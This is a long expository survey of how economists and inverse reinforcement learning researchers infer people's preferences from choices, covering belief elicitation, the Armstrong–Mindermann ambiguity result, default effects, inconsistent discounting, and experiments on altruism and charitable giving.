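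Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, examine how much one can test without knowing beliefs exactly. They assume that people welcome any change that makes everyone better off, as long as nobody else gains more than they do, and that proposers expect responders to feel the same way. These assumptions rule out certain cycles of choice across games with different budgets, such as picking one division when another was available and then picking the other when the first was available and cheaper. Of 83 proposers, 69 made no such choices, and nine of the remaining 14 came arbitrarily close to consistency. Most proposers therefore behaved as if they had stable preferences and reasonable beliefs, but the test does not show whether an even split came from kindness or caution.

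### Asking people what they expect

Manski argues that economists should ask people for their beliefs instead of assuming them. Economists commonly assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that they know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible because people who try to learn these probabilities face the same difficulties as economists. A student deciding whether to go to university has to estimate how much a degree would raise her income, which labour economists still argue about.

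Wrong assumptions about expectations can badly distort estimates of preferences. Suppose students ignore their own ability when they predict what a degree would earn them, but a researcher assumes that they take it into account. Manski found that the researcher may then conclude from their choices that students do not care about earnings at all. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly used surveys to ask people what probabilities they assign to events such as losing a job or becoming a victim of crime. Manski suggests letting people who are unsure of the probabilities answer with a range.

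Survey answers depend on people being willing and able to report what they think, so experimenters often pay for accuracy. Under a quadratic scoring rule, a person receives a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of her error. This gives a risk-neutral person a reason to report her true belief, but only if money is worth the same to her whichever outcome occurs.

In an example from Tsakas, a woman's husband is paralysed by a neurological illness, and we want to know how likely she thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. But she may enjoy money more if he is well. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference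 implies a chance of 75 per cent. Paying her by the scoring rule would not correct the error. If she believed the chance was 75 per cent, she would report 90 per cent, because the penalty matters more to her if he recovers.

In many applications, people have a stake in the outcome they are asked to estimate, which may bias their answers. Tsakas mentions research that combined women's estimates of their chances of pregnancy with their choice of contraceptive to infer how they felt about becoming pregnant. That method needs accurate estimates, which the women's stake in the outcome may prevent. A related problem arises when people rate an AI system's work after seeing only part of what it did, because their approval may reflect a false belief about the rest.

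His remedy is to ask about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The researcher asks the wife how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. Once she knows how his health turned out, she has no reason to care which treatment he had, so paying her for accuracy in the usual way works.

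Say she answers 80 per cent and 40 per cent. If *p* is the probability she gives to his recovery, these answers fit the known chance of receiving the drug only if 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.5, so *p* = 0.25. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since half the patients get the placebo, she must think that a patient on the placebo has a 10 per cent chance of recovery, the same chance she gave before the trial came up.

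The method replaces one assumption with several milder ones. She must not care about the treatment once she knows the result, which would be false if the drug had lasting side effects. She must also accept the 50 per cent figure and believe that the placebo makes no difference. Researchers cannot test these assumptions from her choices, but they can check whether her two answers differ. If the answers were equal, every value of *p* would fit. Tsakas compares proxies to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers also look for a setting that makes their assumptions believable.

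### Splitting behaviour into aims and planning

Knowing someone's beliefs is not enough to infer her preferences if she makes mistakes when acting on those beliefs. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people choose well apart from random noise, as in the softmax rule. But many errors are systematic, and a repeated error looks like a preference. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what one can infer about people's preferences without assuming anything about how well they plan.

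One model describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy, a choice of action in every state. An observer who has watched for long enough knows the person's policy, π, and tries to infer *p* and *R* from it. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

Imagine that the traveller refuses every offer of a cheaper ticket. At least three pairs fit.

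| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting | What she does | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Refuses | Keeping her ticket |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Refuses | Switching to the cheaper ticket |
| Refuses whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Refuses | Either |

The same construction works for any behaviour. A person looks perfectly rational if her reward is 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for everything else. Reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner choose the worst action makes her look perfectly anti-rational. If the planner contains a fixed list of what she does in every state, her reward can be zero everywhere.

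Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. This ambiguity is much worse than the one from potential shaping in the last section, which left the ranking of plans unchanged. Here, two reward functions that fit the observed policy can rank all plans in opposite orders.

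An assistant cannot eliminate the risk from this ambiguity by acting cautiously. Suppose it must either keep or switch the traveller's ticket, and one action is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If it picks the wrong one, she loses 2 compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, whichever action she prefers, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this result from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals: whatever the assistant does, some reward function will make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

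Results like this, which show that no method works well without assumptions, are called no-free-lunch theorems. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2018 reviewers thought that this result added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and that the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When there are too many possible explanations, scientists often prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability before anyone looks at the data. One might expect this prior to favour a sensible account of the traveller over the claim that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

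Favouring simple explanations doesn't separate preferences from mistakes, because the absurd explanations are short too. A program that describes any compatible planner and reward needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, and it will produce the policy. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy. Starting from the policy, a few more instructions are enough to write down each of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language.

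Reversing the signs causes a further problem. If the true pair is *p* and *R*, the pair −*p* and −*R*, which reverses both the planner and the reward, gives the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the program. If those signs take four extra bits, a prior that halves the probability for each bit makes the true pair 16 times as likely as the reversed one. Observing more behaviour cannot improve these odds, and they depend on the choice of programming language. An AI system that acted on the reversed pair would pursue the opposite of everything the person wants.

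The simplest pairs include absurd ones, but this doesn't prove that the true pair is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and they give several arguments. A realistic planner would have to describe human errors in detail, for instance why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake. In the NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer first called a formal version of the conjecture a strong and unjustified assumption, but found the explanation in the reply convincing.

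Showing that people are complicated does not show that a simpler description of their behaviour exists, which is a fair criticism of the conjecture. If wants and planning actually produce behaviour, the true pair may be complicated and still be the shortest description of it. Physicists do not give up on simplicity just because the laws of physics could also be written as a list of everything that happens. But even if this criticism is right, the reversed pair is still almost as simple as the true one.

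The comparison with physics also fails when someone acts on the result. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could build the same satellite using either theory. Two accounts of a person's preferences may also predict the same behaviour, but an AI system that maximised one could act very differently from a system that maximised the other.

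Observing the consultant in more environments would not help either. Watching her during the rail fault separated her possible rewards because we assumed that she planned well both before and during it. Without this assumption, a competent person and someone with the opposite rewards who always does the opposite of what she wants would behave the same way on every railway. A list of what the consultant does in one environment can also be extended to all the others. The observer needs some information about her planning or her reward that does not come from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They note that people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

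### Trusting some choices more than others

Some welfare economists deal with inconsistent choices without looking for a reward behind them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) argue that choices should guide policy because they are choices, whatever produced them. They separate the available options from the conditions in which a person chooses, such as the order of a list or which option is the default. Roughly, one option is unambiguously better than another if, under all of these conditions, the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel leave the two options unranked.

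The approach is more informative if we can discard some of the conflicting choices. Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding those in which the person misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. We don't infer from this that the visitors wanted to be hit. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from psychology, brain scans or a simple test of what the person knew. They count a choice as a mistake if she made it under such a misunderstanding and it conflicts with what she chose when she understood her options.

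By this standard, the traveller who misread the fare made a mistake if she would have accepted after reading it correctly. An analyst could also keep her choice as evidence but reinterpret it. If she thought the new ticket cost €20 more, her refusal shows that she did not want to pay extra for the same train. Bernheim and Rangel think that analysts rarely know enough about people's thinking to reinterpret choices this way, though they cite Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin for cases where it may be possible. They also report that Kőszegi and Rabin consider choices alone insufficient to identify preferences.

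Both methods rest on normative assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel assume that a choice deserves respect if the person understood her options. Someone who reinterprets a choice assumes that the person chose well among the options she thought she had. Both methods rule out the anti-rational traveller by assumption rather than by observation. Bernheim and Rangel's method is also of little use when nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia. They then suggest using the choices of similar people whose thinking is unimpaired.

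Researchers usually see each person choose only once, so they cannot tell whose choices would have changed under other conditions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that comparing groups can help. Suppose a company randomly assigns customers to an opt-in or an opt-out policy for the use of their data, and 40 per cent allow it under opt-in while 65 per cent allow it under opt-out. If making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it, the 40 per cent who opted in would also have agreed under the other policy, and the 35 per cent who opted out would have refused either way. The remaining 25 per cent accept whatever the default is.

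Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same thing under both policies choose what they prefer. Of these consistent customers, 40 out of 75, or 53 per cent, prefer to share their data. We cannot tell from the other quarter's choices what they prefer, so the share among all customers is only set-identified, between 40 and 65 per cent. If some people might react against a default, the range widens to between 5 and 100 per cent.

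Narrowing the range requires knowing how people who follow defaults differ from the rest. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing customers with similar characteristics, or using something like time pressure, which may make people rely more on the default without changing what they prefer. When they applied their methods to company pension plans, they found that employees who were more sensitive to the default also tended to have a stronger preference for joining, so treating the consistent employees as typical would have given the wrong answer.

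The assumption that people prefer an option if they choose it under every default fails when they make the same mistake each time. A customer who never understands what a company will do with her data may agree to share it whichever option is the default, and so count as someone who wants to share it. Consistent choices are good evidence that the default had no effect, but not that people chose without error.

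### Learning how people go wrong

Another response is to study mistakes where the goal is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when the observer sees only behaviour, but an experimenter can pay people to pursue a particular goal and see how often they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann describe research that learns the planner from such examples, or by assuming that the planner is not too far from noisily rational.

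Suppose we pay the traveller to identify the cheaper of two tickets, and she picks the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. We then watch her accept 26 per cent of the assistant's real offers. If she wants to accept a share *w* of them and does the opposite of what she wants 10 per cent of the time, then

0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.26,

which gives *w* = 0.2. If she had picked the wrong ticket 90 per cent of the time in the paid task, the same calculation would give *w* = 0.8. The paid task therefore tells us whether she tends to do what she wants or the opposite, which her everyday behaviour could not.

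This works only if she cared about winning the money and plans the same way in both settings. If she reads the real offers late in the evening and gets 20 per cent of them wrong, *w* is only 0.1. The normative assumption is that the experimenter has correctly identified her goal in the paid task, because her answers there are wrong only if she was trying to find the cheaper ticket.

Researchers can also write a particular bias into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the present. Evans and colleagues make the normative assumption that these departures from an ideal planner are errors and that the rest of a person's behaviour reflects what she wants. The choice of which departures to include can determine which preferences are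 inferred. A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts an account in which someone drinks coffee by mistake with one in which she avoids heroin by mistake. Both accounts might predict her behaviour perfectly, but an assistant acting on the second would offer her heroin.

Goldin and Reck raise the same concern about models of how people respond to defaults and other framing, because competing models can be hard to tell apart yet lead to different conclusions about welfare. Their assumptions hold in many such models, so their conclusions about preferences are more limited but depend less on choosing the right model.

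### When people discount the future inconsistently

Much remains ambiguous even when the analyst has the right model of a bias, as the weight people give to the future shows. The consultant had a constant discount factor, so each further day of delay reduced the value of a reward by the same proportion. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. It gives a reward *t* periods away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* measures impatience, so each further period of delay reduces the reward's value by a smaller proportion than the last. People who discount this way can change their minds simply because time passes.

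*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a woman deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising in the next period, and 30 for the benefits in the period after that. At either stage she can instead go home for a reward of 0. With *k* = 1, the discount weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 when she joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

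When a person plans to exercise but will later prefer to go home, her behaviour depends on how she handles this conflict. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive person joins a gym because she expects to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home and never joins. With a constant discount factor, all three would do the same thing.

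Skalse and Abate then add noise to these choices with a softmax rule. They assume the analyst knows the discounting, the amount of noise, where each action leads and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. In settings that are certain to end after a limited number of steps, the analyst can then identify the rewards up to a modified form of potential shaping. The remaining ambiguity matters because the modified shaping can change which plan is best for someone with a constant discount factor.

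The two reward functions below fit the same naive gym member. Her discounting is the same in both columns, and her choice probabilities are calculated with one unit of noise.

| | She wants the benefits of exercise | She likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Chance that she joins | 73% | 73% |
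| Chance that she exercises once she has joined | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan with a constant discount factor of 0.9 | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

In the left-hand column, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 with the constant discount factor, so an assistant that corrected her impatience would try to get her to the gym, whereas in the right-hand column it would leave her alone. A person with a constant discount factor and the right-hand rewards would also produce these probabilities, so we cannot even tell from the records whether she is impatient.

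Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every setting that is certain to end, unless the two ways of discounting agree on how much the next period counts relative to the present. The exclusion restrictions from the last section can help identify how someone discounts, but they would not remove this ambiguity, because the proof already takes her discounting as known. Observing a different choice could help distinguish the two sets of rewards. If the gym also offered a membership that forced her to exercise, she would find it as attractive as the ordinary one under the left-hand rewards and less attractive under the right-hand rewards.

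Even if the analyst learned that she wants the benefits, he would still have to decide whether joining or going home was the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who prefers one option in advance and the other when the time comes. One might trust the earlier choice because distance protects her from temptation, or the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. The analyst could ask her which choice should count, but she would have to answer in advance, and an answer given at a distance cannot show whether distance improves her judgement. Bernheim and Rangel prefer to count both choices and accept that neither option is unambiguously better for her.

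## Testing for concern about other people

Even if we know what a person believes and trust her to plan well, we may not be able to tell whether she cares about anyone else. In the notation *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *r*, *h*, *d*), caring about others means that her utility depends on *x*₂, what other people get. Purchases provide plenty of evidence about preferences, but in a competitive market they often don't show whether she cares about others. Gifts are better evidence, although people also give because they enjoy giving, because a fundraiser is standing at the door, or because they want to look generous.

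### Why purchases hide concern for others

Carla has €54 to spend on apples at €1 each and pears at €2 each. Her pleasure from eating them is the square root of the number of apples plus the square root of the number of pears. Her neighbour David has the same tastes but only €6. He buys four apples and one pear, which gives him a pleasure of 2 + 1 = 3. Carla's utility is her own pleasure plus a weight times David's. The weight is 0 if she is indifferent to him, 0.5 if she is altruistic and −0.5 if she is spiteful.

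| What Carla does | Utility with weight 0 | Utility with weight 0.5 | Utility with weight −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 36 apples and 9 pears | 9.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Buys 18 apples and 18 pears | 8.5 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Buys 4 apples and 25 pears | 7.0 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Gives David €6, then buys 32 apples and 8 pears | 8.5 | 10.6 | 6.4 |

If Carla can only buy fruit for herself, 36 apples and 9 pears is the best basket whatever weight she gives David. He eats the same fruit whichever basket she picks, so her concern for him adds 1.5 to the utility of every basket, or subtracts 1.5 from it. Changing the prices or her income would change the basket, but the new basket would again be the same for all three weights.

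Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, proved exactly which kinds of concern stay hidden in this way. They call preferences separable if a person's ranking of her own baskets does not depend on what other people consume or could afford. Her utility then has the form

*V*(*m*(*x*), what others consume, what everyone can afford),

where *x* is her own basket, *m* measures how good it is for her apart from any social comparison, and *V* rises with *m*. The theorem assumes that she always prefers more of each good for herself and that her demand varies smoothly with prices and income. Under these assumptions, her demand is independent of other people's consumption and budgets if and only if her preferences are separable.

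One half of the proof follows the example. Since *V* rises with *m*, the basket with the highest *m* also gives the highest *V*, whatever David has. For the other half, suppose her purchases depend only on prices and her own income. A theorem by Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa then lets us use her demand to construct a function *m* that ranks her baskets. This ranking holds whatever David has, so his situation can affect how well off she is overall but not how she ranks the baskets.

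Heidhues and Riedel, in *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?*, explain the result through the rate at which Carla would trade pears for apples. This rate is the ratio of what one more apple and one more pear would add to her utility:

(∂*V*/∂*m* · ∂*m*/∂apples) / (∂*V*/∂*m* · ∂*m*/∂pears) = (∂*m*/∂apples) / (∂*m*/∂pears).

David's situation enters Carla's marginal rate of substitution only through ∂*V*/∂*m*, which cancels. She buys fruit until this rate equals the price ratio, so her concern for him doesn't affect what she buys.

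If everyone has separable preferences, market prices are also the same as they would be if everyone were selfish. Data on all purchases by all consumers would identify how each person ranks her own baskets, but they would be consistent with any weight Carla might put on David's pleasure.

Some concerns about other people are not separable. If Carla wants a bigger car than David's, her demand for cars depends on what he drives, and we can detect this from her purchases. We would still have to rule out that she bought a similar car because his had proved reliable.

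The theorem covers concern about other people's opportunities. Dufwenberg and colleagues mention someone who wants every family to be able to afford child care, whether or not they use it. If this wish doesn't change how she ranks baskets of goods for herself, it won't affect what she buys.

The best-known economic models of fairness are separable too. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model assumes that people dislike inequality, and dislike it at least as much when they are behind as when they are ahead. For two people, Dufwenberg and colleagues write it as

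*V* = *m*₁ − α max(*m*₂ − *m*₁, 0) − β max(*m*₁ − *m*₂, 0), with α ≥ β ≥ 0 and β < 1.

Carla is better off than David, so her utility is (1 − β)*m*₁ + β*m*₂. Because β is less than 1, her utility still rises with *m*₁, and she still buys 36 apples and 9 pears. In Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's model, people dislike being far from the average. In Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's, they care about the total and about whoever is worst off. In both models, people can care a good deal about others and still shop as if they were selfish.

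The hidden concern still matters when we judge the market outcome. In the last row of the table, Carla gives David €6. If Carla is altruistic, this gift makes both her and David better off, so the market outcome without it is inefficient by their own preferences. If a government took the €6 from her in tax and gave it to him, a selfish Carla would lose 0.5 units of utility, a spiteful one would lose 1.1, and an altruistic one would gain 0.1. An analyst who had seen only her shopping could not tell which of these would happen.

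### When concern for others affects behaviour

The equivalence no longer holds if Carla can give money away. With a weight of 0.5, she gives €6, leaving her with €48 and David with €12. With a weight of 0 or −0.5, she gives nothing. To tell indifference from spite, we would need to offer her a way to harm David. If she is spiteful, she would pay up to €16.50 to make him lose his €6, whereas if she is indifferent, she would pay nothing.

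The market theorem does not apply to purchases that also transfer income to other people. The traveller's choice of ticket, for example, changes what her usual travel agent earns.

A person who gives nothing may still care about the other person. With these tastes, Carla gives to David only if her weight exceeds the square root of the ratio of his income to hers. If David has €6 and Carla has €54, that threshold is one third. If she gives nothing, her weight is at most one third, but it could be 0.3, 0 or negative. If David had €13.50 or more and Carla still had €54, she would give nothing even with a weight of 0.5.

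People who care about someone may also give only if others agree to give too. In an example adapted from Dufwenberg and colleagues, two people have €1 each and a third has nothing. Each of the first two values a euro in the third person's hands as much as two thirds of a euro in her own. Neither gives alone, because she would lose €1 and gain the equivalent of €2/3. If both gave, each would lose €1 and gain the equivalent of €4/3. An observer who saw no gifts might conclude that neither cared about the third person, although both would sign an agreement to give.

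Heidhues and Riedel show that choices about public goods also reveal concern for others. Suppose Carla decides how much to pay towards a street lamp that lights David's door as well as hers. If she is selfish, she pays until another euro spent on light would be worth the same to her as a euro spent on fruit. At that point, paying slightly more would leave her almost no worse off but make David better off. An altruist would therefore pay more and a spiteful person less. However, to infer from her payment how much weight she puts on David's welfare, we would have to know how much she values the light for herself.

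Risk can have a similar effect. Suppose Carla envies David whenever he is richer than she is, and he will be richer if the summer is wet but poorer if it is dry. If she starts from the plan that is best for her own consumption, moving a little money from dry summers to wet ones barely reduces the benefit she gets from consumption, and she will feel less envy in wet summers. Her choice of savings or insurance therefore depends on his income.

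Heidhues and Riedel's result holds only if another person's pleasure changes how much someone values an extra unit of their own. It doesn't for an altruist who gives the other person's pleasure a fixed weight, such as 0.5, so that altruism would stay hidden even under uncertainty. They also show that if total resources are the same in every state and people are averse to risk, an equilibrium in which selfish people insure themselves fully usually remains an equilibrium when people care about fairness. Choices under risk are therefore less dependable evidence of concern for others than gifts are.

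The theorem also fails if someone would rather have less for herself. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a β above 1 would make Carla so uncomfortable about having more than David that she would leave some of her money unspent. This would be visible in her purchases, but the standard models exclude it by assumption.

### Varying the price of a gift

Experimenters often study giving with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who cannot reject the split. Fear of rejection, which could explain generous offers in the ultimatum game, therefore cannot explain generosity in this one.

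We learn little from a single division about how much someone would give if giving cost more or less. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) therefore varied the price of giving, which is the amount the giver loses for each dollar the recipient gains. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous partner under eight or eleven budgets. Each token was worth between one and four points, often more to one person than to the other, and each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters then carried out one randomly chosen decision.

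| Points per token for giver and recipient | Price of giving | Tokens to divide | Average number passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 40 | 3.4 | 9% |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 40 | 8.0 | 20% |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 60 | 12.7 | 21% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 60 | 14.6 | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 60 | 19.4 | 32% |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 40 | 12.8 | 32% |
| 1 and 4 | 1/4 | 40 | 14.8 | 37% |

Students passed a larger share of their tokens when giving was cheaper. Only the 34 students in the last session faced prices of 4 and 1/4.

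Andreoni and Miller then asked whether each student's choices could come from a single ranking of payoffs to herself and her partner. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 30 cents to her if she keeps it or 10 cents to her partner if she passes it. She passes them all, so she gets nothing and her partner gets $4. When the values are reversed, she keeps them all, so she gets $4 and her partner gets nothing. In the first case, she could have had $4.20 and left her partner $2.60, which is better for both than her second choice. In the second case, she could have had $2.60 and left her partner $4.20, which is better for both than her first choice. If she likes both of them to have more money, her first choice implies that she would rather her partner have the $4, and her second implies that she would rather have it herself, so no single ranking can explain both choices.

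The generalised axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of the title, rules out such contradictions, including longer cycles. Of the 176 students, 18 violated it or one of two related axioms, but only three by more than a small margin. The test was fairly demanding, since random choices would have produced violations 78 per cent of the time with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* links violations in newer data to extreme prices, and finds that less extreme prices would remove most people's inconsistencies.

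The students' choices differed greatly. Forty kept everything under every budget, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever could get more for them. Andreoni and Miller assigned the rest to the nearest of these three patterns, which put 47 per cent in the selfish group, 30 per cent in the equalising group and 22 per cent in the group that maximised the total. An average weight on other people's payoffs would describe few of them well. When the price of giving rises, a student who wants equal payoffs has to pass more tokens, while one who wants the largest total passes none, even if both gave the same amount at a price of 1.

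In the last session, Andreoni and Miller tested for spite or envy. They fixed the division of tokens and let the student choose what every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If she held 10 tokens and her partner 130, choosing 10 cents gave her $1 and her partner $13, while choosing 6 cents gave her 60 cents and her partner $7.80. Eight of the 34 students gave up money in at least one of five such decisions, mostly when they were behind. This is evidence of spite or envy, which ordinary dictator games cannot detect because a spiteful person and a selfish one would both keep everything. However, no single well-behaved ranking of payoffs could explain the choices of four of the eight, so their reasons are less clear.

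### Different reasons for the same gift

Andreoni and Miller's test shows that most students acted as if they had a stable ranking of payoffs, but it does not show why they gave. They may have cared about the recipient's situation, which economists call altruism, or enjoyed the act of giving, which economists call warm glow. People may also give under social pressure, because refusing someone who asks is unpleasant, or to protect their image in other people's eyes or their own. In their simplest forms, these motives would lead people to respond differently when the circumstances of a gift change.

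| Why she gives | Someone else has already helped the recipient | She has advance notice of a request | The recipient will never know she had a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | She gives less | She makes sure she is there | She still gives |
| Warm glow | She gives the same | She makes sure she is there | She still gives |
| Social pressure | She gives the same | She avoids the request | She stops giving |
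| Image in the recipient's eyes | She gives the same | It depends on how avoidance looks | She stops giving |
| Image in her own eyes | She gives the same | It depends on how she sees avoidance | She still gives |

Only the first column separates altruism from warm glow. Suppose the altruistic Carla learns that someone else has given David €5, bringing his total to €11. Her best gift falls from €6 to €2, which leaves her with €52 and him with €13. If she gave €6 for the pleasure of giving, David's new income would not change her gift. In a standard dictator game the recipient starts with nothing, so the gift and the recipient's payoff are the same number, and observed gifts cannot distinguish the two motives.

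The prices in Andreoni and Miller's experiment rule out one narrow form of warm glow. Under two of the budgets, students had 60 tokens worth one point each to themselves, so giving away a token cost them the same under both. They passed 14.6 tokens on average when a token was worth one point to the recipient, and 19.4 when it was worth two. If all of them had cared only about how much they sacrificed, these averages would have been equal. But someone whose warm glow depends on how much the recipient gains would respond to the price much as an altruist would.

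### Giving people a chance to avoid the fundraiser

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports an experiment on whether people who gave at the door had wanted to be asked. In 2008, fundraisers visited 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar hazard research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, which gave a one-hour window for the visit. A third group received a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

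In their model, a person's utility is what she gets from the money she keeps, plus what she gets from giving, minus a cost of social pressure. The pressure is greatest if she refuses outright, falls as she gives more, and disappears at an amount they set at $10. If she knows the fundraiser is coming, she should try to be at home if she enjoys giving, and try to be out, or tick the box if there is one, if she gives only because of the pressure.

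The table gives the results for both charities together, with controls for the fundraiser, date, place and time of day.

| | No warning | Change with a flyer | Change with a flyer and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | −3.9 points | −9.7 points |
| Gave $10 or less | 4% | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Gave more than $10 | 2% | +0.2 points | No change |

Fewer people opened the door when they knew who was coming, and more people avoided the visit when it was easier to do so. The ordinary flyer hardly changed the share who gave, perhaps because it led some willing givers to stay home and some reluctant ones to avoid the visit. The flyer with the box roughly halved small gifts and left larger ones unchanged. This fits the model, in which pressure alone never leads anyone to give more than $10.

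The evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on opening the door. Without the controls, slightly more households gave to the hospital with the box than without any warning. With the controls, which are needed because not every version of the visit ran in every period, the estimate becomes a fall, but it is not statistically significant for the hospital alone. The model also predicts that people who open the door after a flyer are more likely to give. With the box they were slightly less likely to give, though this difference could be due to chance.

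To measure the pressure in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how much money affects whether people open the door. In further experiments, they asked 11,900 households to complete a survey of five or ten minutes for $0, $5 or $10, sometimes with a flyer beforehand. They could then compare how much a payment increased people's willingness to open the door with how much the prospect of a fundraiser reduced it. They estimated that refusing cost people $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. By their estimates, three quarters of the households felt no altruism towards these charities, and half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. A visit for the hospital left the average household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10.

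These amounts depend on the model, but the drop in the number of people opening the door does not. That drop could still have other explanations. A flyer might make a charity look less respectable, but then we would expect large gifts to fall too. People might want to give but dislike spending time with a fundraiser, yet they could have given by post or online, and only one household did. The near absence of such gifts also counts against altruism as the main motive, but it is compatible with a warm glow that people feel only when they give in person.

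Concern for image is harder to rule out. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that about one household in ten ticked the box, even though the fundraiser and perhaps the neighbours could see it. But ticking a box may be less embarrassing than refusing someone face to face, so people who care about their image might still prefer it.

The design therefore separates people who want the encounter from people who want to avoid it. It was not meant to separate altruism from warm glow or prestige, all of which make the encounter welcome. It also measures the response to only one request. A household that hides from a fundraiser may already give generously to other charities, so its behaviour at the door is weak evidence of how much it cares about sick children.

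### Leaving quietly, hiding the choice and avoiding information

Laboratory experiments can control more closely what the recipient knows. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let people leave a $10 dictator game with $9, in which case the recipient got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third were willing to leave. Staying was better both for people who cared only about their own money, since they could keep $10, and for people who also wanted the recipient to have money, since they could keep $9 and give $1. No utility function that depends only on the two payoffs and increases with the person's own payoff can explain leaving.

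A dictator who pays to leave the game without the recipient learning of it may want to avoid the recipient's bad opinion, or may be concerned for the recipient's feelings. Recipients may be disappointed to get nothing if they know that someone else had $10 to share, but not if they never find out. Both motives lead to the same choice to leave. Since Chen and Schonger count reputation as an outcome, even a consequentialist in their sense could pay to leave.

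The available options can affect how much people give, even when nobody can leave the game. Capraro, Halpern and Perc, in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe a 2007 experiment by John List in which the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70 per cent gave something, most commonly $2.50. List let another group either give up to $5 or take $1 from the recipient. Only 20 per cent took the dollar, but the most common choice was now to give nothing.

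The second version still allowed every gift that the first did, so a fixed ranking of payoffs cannot explain why people who would have given $2.50 now gave nothing. Giving nothing may have looked mean when it was the least generous option, but acceptable when people could also take money. Andreoni and Miller's students chose consistently as the price of giving changed, but all their ordinary budgets ranged from keeping everything to giving everything. If we use such choices to estimate how much weight people put on others' payoffs, the estimate may not predict what the same people would do with other options.

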